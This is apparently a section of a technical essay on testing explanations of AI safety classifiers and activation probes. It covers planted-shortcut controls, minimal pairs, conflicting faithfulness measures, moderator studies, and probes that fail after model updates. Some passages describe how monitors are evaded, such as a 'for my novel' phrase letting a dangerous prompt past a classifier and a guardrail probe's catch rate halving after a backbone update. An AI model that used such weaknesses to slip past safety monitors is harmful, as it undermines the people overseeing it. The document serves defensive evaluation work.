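These percentages come from a single training run per classifier. The planted words were also new symbols that perfectly predicted the label. Real shortcuts usually consist of ordinary words and predict the label less reliably, so they may be harder to find.

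### Why the planted word needs a control

A method that highlights any unusual word would do well in this test even if it ignored the classifier. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested for a similar effect in images. They trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it did not help to predict the animal. The third had no watermarks.

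The classifiers from the first version had learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 when the watermark indicated dogs, but 0.79 when it was equally common on both animals. All five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in these classifiers, giving its area about twice the average credit. But the methods also highlighted it in the other classifiers. Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in credit, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%.

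Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods respond mainly to how much a structure stands out in the image. But some of the credit the methods give to watermarks may be faithful. Classifiers trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.90 on clean images and 0.85 on images where watermarks were more common on dogs, so the watermarks evidently changed their scores. An attribution method should give credit to any feature that changes the score, even if that feature doesn't help tell cats from dogs.

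A developer who plants a word in the training data as a shortcut should also train a control classifier on data in which the word is equally common in safe and unsafe examples. The developer then inserts the word into test prompts and measures how much it changes each classifier's score. If the score changes only for the classifier with the shortcut, but the explanation method highlights the word for both, the method fails the test.

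*Hide and Seek* (2026) plants a coloured block in a share of the training images, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, and trains a separate classifier at each level. A good explanation method should assign less importance to the real content of the image as the classifier relies more on the block. This is a stricter test than only comparing classifiers with and without a shortcut.

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tests a method that measures how much the image and the text each contribute in classifiers that combine them, then compares this with normal cases. The method flagged every case with a planted image shortcut and 73.8% of those with a planted text shortcut, with no false alarms. A more sensitive setting caught 81.0% of the text shortcuts but raised false alarms on 4.4% and 6.7% of normal inputs in two datasets. Those percentages would fit 2 of 45 and 2 of 30 inputs, and with samples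 that small, a method with a true false-alarm rate of about 4% could still produce no false alarms.

Passing a test with a planted shortcut shows that a method can find that kind of shortcut in that kind of classifier. It doesn't show that a word the method highlights in an ordinary prompt is also a shortcut, and it provides little evidence about other kinds of shortcut, such as length. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that human highlights can't serve as the answer key for such a test, because they show what people consider important, which may differ from what the classifier uses.

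### Predicting new minimal pairs

The most direct test of an explanation is to use it to predict results that nobody has seen yet. The analyst writes minimal pairs (prompts that differ in only one detail), records which prompts the classifier should flag if the explanation is right, and only then runs the classifier. One pair might be "How to kill a computer process?" and "How to stop a computer process?"

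The predictions need a baseline, because many prompts are easy to judge without an explanation. Suppose reviewers who have the explanation predict 80% of the verdicts correctly, and reviewers without it predict 65%. If the predictions are independent and each group sees 50 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2 to 32 percentage points, so the explanation may not have helped. With 200 prompts per group, the interval runs from 6 to 24 points.

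Dasgupta and colleagues measure how widely an explanation holds by calculating the share of all inputs it applies to that get the same verdict as the original input. They call this share sufficiency, but it differs from the ERASER measure of the same name. If the explanation is "flagged because it contains 'kill'", the analyst collects other prompts with "kill" and counts how many the classifier flags. The result depends on where the prompts come from. The classifier might flag 95% of them on a forum full of threats and 30% on a programming site, so the analyst has to repeat the count for each place where people will use the explanation.

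This measure works only for explanations that apply to more than one input. A list of SHAP values to three decimal places is practically unique to its prompt, so the analyst first has to turn it into a general claim, such as "'kill' raises the score unless the text is about software".

The pairs should test both adding and removing a feature. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* did this with 100 pairs of sentences, using a sentiment probe on SAE features from the language model GPT-2. For some pairs, the researchers added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, and for others they deleted the only emotional word. They tested whether SHAP gave more credit to the features the edit had changed than to random ones. The AUC was 0.792 for additions but only 0.520 for deletions, which is close to guessing. Yet in 77% of the deletions, GPT-2's own preference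 for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word shifted in the expected direction.

The researchers suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect. Still, a feature can change without mattering to the probe, so a low AUC doesn't prove that SHAP described the probe wrongly. The researchers also measured how switching features off changed GPT-2's output, although the attributions were meant to explain the probe. For a safety probe, the analyst should measure the effect of each edit on the probe's score.

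Minimal pairs can mislead if one person writes both the explanation and all the pairs, since that person may avoid cases that don't fit the explanation without noticing. A colleague who doesn't know the explanation can write some of the pairs. Even then, the results hold only for the kinds of prompts in the pairs, so testing on whole held-out datasets is still needed to show how the classifier does on a new source.

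### When the measures disagree

Developers comparing several explanations often calculate many measures at once. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, show that the choice of measure can decide which explanation ranks best. They trained BERT-based hate-speech detectors on about 20,000 English posts and 7,000 Portuguese comments in which people had marked the words that justified their labels. Most versions also learned to direct their attention weights to those words. They then used the attention weights as the explanation and compared about ten versions per language.

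They calculated each version's agreement with the human marks, its comprehensiveness, and its sufficiency. For the last two they used both a "hard" form, which removes or keeps whole words, and a "soft" form, which weakens every word according to its attention weight. The table gives correlations between these measures across the versions.

| Pair of measures | Sign if they agree | English | Portuguese |
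|---|---|---|---|
| Hard comprehensiveness and hard sufficiency | − | −0.52 | −0.74 |
| Soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency | − | −0.67 | −0.90 |
| Hard and soft comprehensiveness | + | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Hard and soft sufficiency | + | −0.46 | −0.21 |
| Ranking of human-marked words and soft comprehensiveness | + | −0.28 | −0.12 |

In Muscato and colleagues' results, comprehensiveness and sufficiency tend to favour the same detectors. They describe the negative correlations between the two measures as a trade-off, but higher comprehensiveness is better and lower sufficiency is better. The results do show a conflict between the hard and soft forms of sufficiency. These are supposed to measure the same property, yet detectors that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

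Depending on the measure, a developer could honestly present one English detector as the most faithful or the least faithful of the ten versions in the main results. It agreed best with the human marks at the level of single words and had the best hard sufficiency, but it also had the lowest soft comprehensiveness, at 0.386, compared with 0.652 for the best version.

These correlations are imprecise. With ten versions, chance is a plausible explanation for any correlation weaker than about 0.63 in either direction, and those in the last three rows are all weaker than that. The researchers used one random seed and only attention weights, so SHAP or Integrated Gradients might give a different pattern. The study gives no reason to treat the measures as interchangeable, but it doesn't establish that they conflict in general.

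Asking people to judge whether an explanation is faithful doesn't show whether it is. Muscato and colleagues had five people rate explanations of 40 posts, including whether removing the highlighted words would probably change the classifier's verdict. The raters often disagreed, and they could only guess the answer. Running the classifier on the posts without those words would have given it directly.

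A developer should choose the measure before seeing the results, based on how people will use the explanation. If moderators will ask users to delete the highlighted phrase, comprehensiveness matters, because the deletion has to remove the flag. If moderators will read only the highlighted words, sufficiency matters more. Agreement with human annotations measures only how plausible the explanation is.

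### Which claim needs which test

| Claim about the classifier | Test it needs |
|---|---|
| "'Kill' comes out on top every time, not by luck" | Repeat with new seeds and new reference inputs |
| "The highlights depend on what the classifier learned" | Randomise the weights and compare signs and order |
| "Without these words, the flag would often disappear" | Mask or infill them, and do the same to matched random words |
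| "These words alone are enough for a flag" | Keep only these words, and compare with keeping as many random ones |
| "No other feature could replace this one" | Remove it, retrain, and compare with removing random features |
| "This method would find a word shortcut in our classifier" | Plant one, and train a control classifier for which the word is uninformative |
| "The classifier will treat similar prompts the same way" | Predict the verdicts on new minimal pairs before running them |
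| "The classifier will work on prompts from a new source" | Hold out whole datasets |

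## Which safety decisions can a tested explanation support?

An explanation can pass all of these tests and still do little to settle a safety decision, because the tests concern only the classifier's score. A moderator has to judge the post itself, and a manager has to decide whether a product is safe enough to sell. Explanations are most useful to the engineers who repair the classifier.

### Debugging the training data

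An engineer can use an explanation to decide what to investigate. A wrong explanation does little harm here, because the engineer tests it by changing the data and retraining the classifier.

*Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification* (2024) reports that "I cannot" appears in 82% of the non-toxic chatbot replies in its data and "I'm sorry" in 81%. If toxic replies contain these phrases less often, a classifier can learn the shortcut of treating an apology as a sign of safety. To see what their own classifier relies on, the researchers remove one block of text at a time and measure the change in score. In their example, the classifier relied mainly on a sentence about reaching the dark web through networks such as Tor, not on the apologies.

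One example can't rule out that a classifier relies on a shortcut. The engineer could add "I'm sorry, I cannot" to several hundred toxic replies that the classifier flags, and count how many are no longer flagged. If many aren't, the training data probably need more toxic replies that contain an apology. After retraining the classifier, the engineer can check the repair by measuring its error rate on replies from another source.

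### Approving a classifier for release

Confirming that a classifier relies on a shortcut is a good reason to delay its release. Reviewers can easily overlook a flaw, as the 200-person study of dog-breed classifiers suggests, so their failure to find a shortcut is a poor reason to approve the release.

Approval has to be based on error rates that the developer measures at the planned threshold and on inputs from new sources. The number of dangerous examples limits how precisely this test can measure the miss rate, and an explanation can't make up for having too few. If a classifier catches all of 300 dangerous prompts, its true miss rate could still be about 1% (the 95% upper limit).

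*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) evaluates explanations by the decisions they support. In one experiment, the language model Qwen3-14B plays a security analyst who must decide whether another model is toxic. It reads a prompt and the other model's reply, with or without descriptions of the one to five most important SAE features. If the analyst decides equally well without the descriptions, they are useless for this decision, even if they are faithful. But a simulated analyst may not react to a persuasive description the way a tired person would.

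A supplier can also make a classifier's explanations misleading, so a buyer should test them independently.

### Reviewing one flagged case

A moderator has to decide whether a flagged post breaks the rules, and an explanation of the classifier's output can at best point to the relevant passage. In controlled studies, highlights from a classifier made this work somewhat easier but did not make it more accurate.

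In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020), 480 people estimated what share of readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, choosing among four ranges such as 50% to 75%. The researchers chose many comments that their classifier had got wrong, so it was right about only 37.5% of the sample. The highlights mark words selected by one part of the classifier. Another part scores only those words, so these highlights are more faithful than most. The table covers four of the six groups, each with 80 people.

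| What people saw with the comment | Right range | Range too low | Range too high | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Classifier's prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

The classifier was usually wrong, but people who saw its prediction agreed with it on 54% of comments, compared with 43% for people who saw only the comment. When highlights were added to the prediction, agreement was 53%, so the highlights made little difference to whether people accepted or rejected wrong verdicts. They did save people about two seconds per comment.

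The second row is more worrying for safety because highlights without a prediction made people underestimate toxicity more often. This may be because the classifier tends to highlight nothing in comments it considers harmless, so people may have taken a lack of highlights as a sign of safety.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, showed 283 people 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as hateful towards Asians, half of them wrongly. Negative feelings rose by an average of 1.7 points among people who saw LIME highlights and 3.4 points among those who saw no explanation. The paper reports no significant gain in accuracy over no explanation. It does report that highlights led to better judgements than counterfactual explanations, which show an edited tweet that the classifier would pass. But the published averages, 47.6% and 46.5%, are too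 close to fit the reported test result, so at least one of these numbers is probably wrong. Both averages are also slightly below chance.

Explanations of the post itself have done better. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 25 professional moderators from Snapchat each judged 2,400 posts. They saw no explanation for a third of the posts, the policy rule for another third, and tags for the rest that marked elements such as the target and the dehumanising comparison. The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post (7.4%), or about 18 minutes over 800 posts. The rule made no difference to speed, and neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly.

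People had written most of these tags, and the researchers planted errors in a fifth of them. The best published model for producing such tags had an F1 score of only 53%. The study therefore shows how much time good tags could save, but software may not be able to produce tags that good.

In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) tested written explanations on 454 crowdworkers, who judged 30 posts, 20 of which a toxicity classifier had got wrong. Explanations by experts, which stated the stereotype a post implied or why it was harmless, raised accuracy by 7.2 points on subtly toxic posts and 7.7 points on harmless posts that looked toxic. Explanations by the language model GPT-3.5 raised accuracy on the subtly toxic posts by only 2.4 points. Both kinds increased the median time per post from about 11 to 15 seconds.

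Wrong explanations can mislead people. GPT-3.5 described one subtly toxic post as harmless, and 39.8% of people who read this explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw no explanation. Calabrese and colleagues found no significant harm from wrong tags, perhaps because their moderators were experienced. The wrong tags also supported the right verdict in half of the cases with planted errors.

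A study of image classifiers, *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023), also found some increase in acceptance. For certain misclassified pictures, highlighting the part that influenced the classifier raised people's average rating of its correctness from 2.83 to 3.04. This evidence is weak because the researchers selected those pictures after seeing the ratings and used a one-sided test (p = 0.036).

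When a wrong verdict would do serious harm, a platform could ask moderators for a first verdict before showing them any explanation. This would probably save less time.

### Investigating a danger that the classifier missed

When a dangerous prompt gets through, the investigator should first reproduce its score using the stored text and the software versions in use at the time. The prompt's wording may have had little to do with the miss if, for example, the software cut off the end of a long message or someone had changed the threshold.

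If the classifier did give the prompt a low score, the investigator can compare it with a similar prompt that the classifier caught. Suppose the weighted sum $z$ is −0.4 for the missed prompt and 1.1 for the caught one, and the threshold is 0. Removing "for my novel" from the missed prompt raises its $z$ to 0.8, so that phrase accounts for most of the difference. To find out whether the phrase also gets other dangerous requests past the classifier, the investigator adds it to 200 that the classifier catches. If 60 of them now get through, the classifier has a serious weakness, but if only two do, the first prompt was probably unusual. The investigator would still have to search the logs to learn how many real requests got through this way.

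Explanations can't show the influence of a feature that the classifier doesn't have. For example, feature attributions for the NEXUS risk score could not show that a user's intent mattered, because intent is not one of the score's features.

Sometimes a classifier misses a harmful prompt for reasons unrelated to the prompt's wording. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports that when version 0.2 of the chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct replaced version 0.1 under an unchanged probe, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. An investigator who only read highlighted words in the missed prompts would probably have misidentified the cause.

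### Why an explanation expires

An explanation describes one version of a classifier. When an update changes the activations that a probe reads, the score and the credit for each word can change even if the probe's weights stay the same. The studies below measured scores rather than explanations, but the change in activations affects both.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four tasks on two language models and applied them unchanged after up to twelve kinds of update. Storing the model's weights with fewer bits caused a large drop in AUC (at least 0.05) in only 1.9% of 840 tests. Light fine-tuning caused a large drop in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method, and left about one probe in seven with an AUC below 0.70. Probes for private information had the highest rate of large drops, at 57% of all their tests, compared with 8% for probes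 that separated unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

The updated models usually still represented the information, but in a different way. New probes trained on these models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also repaired the old probes, without labels, by mapping the new activations back to the old ones. This recovered at least half of the lost AUC, the threshold for success, in all 111 cases that needed repair.

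AUC doesn't show whether a threshold still works after an update. Suppose harmless prompts have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.33 above their average, so 1% of them raise an alarm. An update then adds 1 to every score. The prompts stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change, but the false alarm rate rises to 9%. SHAP values for the score $z$ don't change either, because they are built from differences between scores and the added 1 cancels out. Comparing them before and after the update therefore wouldn't reveal the problem.

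Shire and Kim found this problem in real models. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then tested the probe with that threshold on a later version of the model. The false alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests, most of which moved a probe from a base model to its chat version. In the other nine tests, mostly on later versions of chat models, the rate at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The two groups also differed in how the models received the prompts, so the type of update may not explain the difference in results. In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC fell by only 0.006. None of the 18 probes would have counted as out of date under Duan's criteria.

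Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the false alarm rate back to within 2% of its target in the first nine tests, without new labels. But in the worst case the probe then caught only 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update. Duan's repair doesn't replace resetting the threshold. When Shire and Kim tried one version of the repair, the ranking stayed good, but the false alarm rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 every time.

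Verdicts can change even without an update. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) tested 768 probes for sentiment and spam while varying two server settings that affect how the computer rounds its results. These were the number of texts the model processed together and the number format. For probes that read the end of the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed between two runs. For probes that read the 20th generated token, 2.76% changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.31 points because most of the changes cancelled out.

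Most of those changes came from differences in the generated text. Where two runs produced the same tokens at the positions Khatri checked, 0.15% of verdicts at the 20th token changed, compared with 12.9% where the tokens differed. With 32-bit numbers, changing only how many texts the model processed together changed none of 201,960 verdicts. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive because they judge harder cases. An investigator should therefore explain a probe's verdict on the stored reply instead of generating the reply again.

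| What changed | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| Only the threshold | False alarm and miss rates; explanations of the score remain valid |
| Server settings | Verdicts on a fixed set of stored texts, compared one by one |
| The language model under a probe | False alarm rate on stored harmless prompts, and the threshold if needed; miss rate on labelled dangerous prompts; explanations still in use and their tests; labels of any SAE features |
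| The classifier itself | All of the above, and tests on held-out datasets |

### Answering a person who contests a decision

An appeal may arrive weeks after the decision, so the operator needs to keep the version of the classifier that made it. An explanation can show the user which passage raised the score. But the user usually wants to know whether the decision was right, and for that a person still has to compare the post with the rules.

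Telling users which change would have avoided the flag can mislead them. In one example, removing a hashtag from an insulting tweet about Chinese people made the classifier pass it, but Nguyen and colleagues considered the remaining text still arguably hateful. Published explanations can also help people evade a classifier, as *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2022) found for some global explanations.

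The European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) generally requires a company that removes a user's post to give a "clear and specific statement of reasons". The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the law or contract term that the post broke and why, and any use of automated tools. All but small platforms must also handle complaints, and they can't leave decisions on those complaints to software alone. A list of words with SHAP values wouldn't meet the duty to give reasons by itself, because it doesn't name a rule or explain how the post broke it.

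Under the General Data Protection Regulation (2016), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software alone makes a decision about them that has legal or similarly serious effects. In a 2025 case about an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that handing over a complex formula is not enough, but suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result.

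Attribution scores alone probably don't meet this standard either, because they don't reliably predict the effect of a change. The company can instead rerun the original classifier on changed data and explain the result in plain language.
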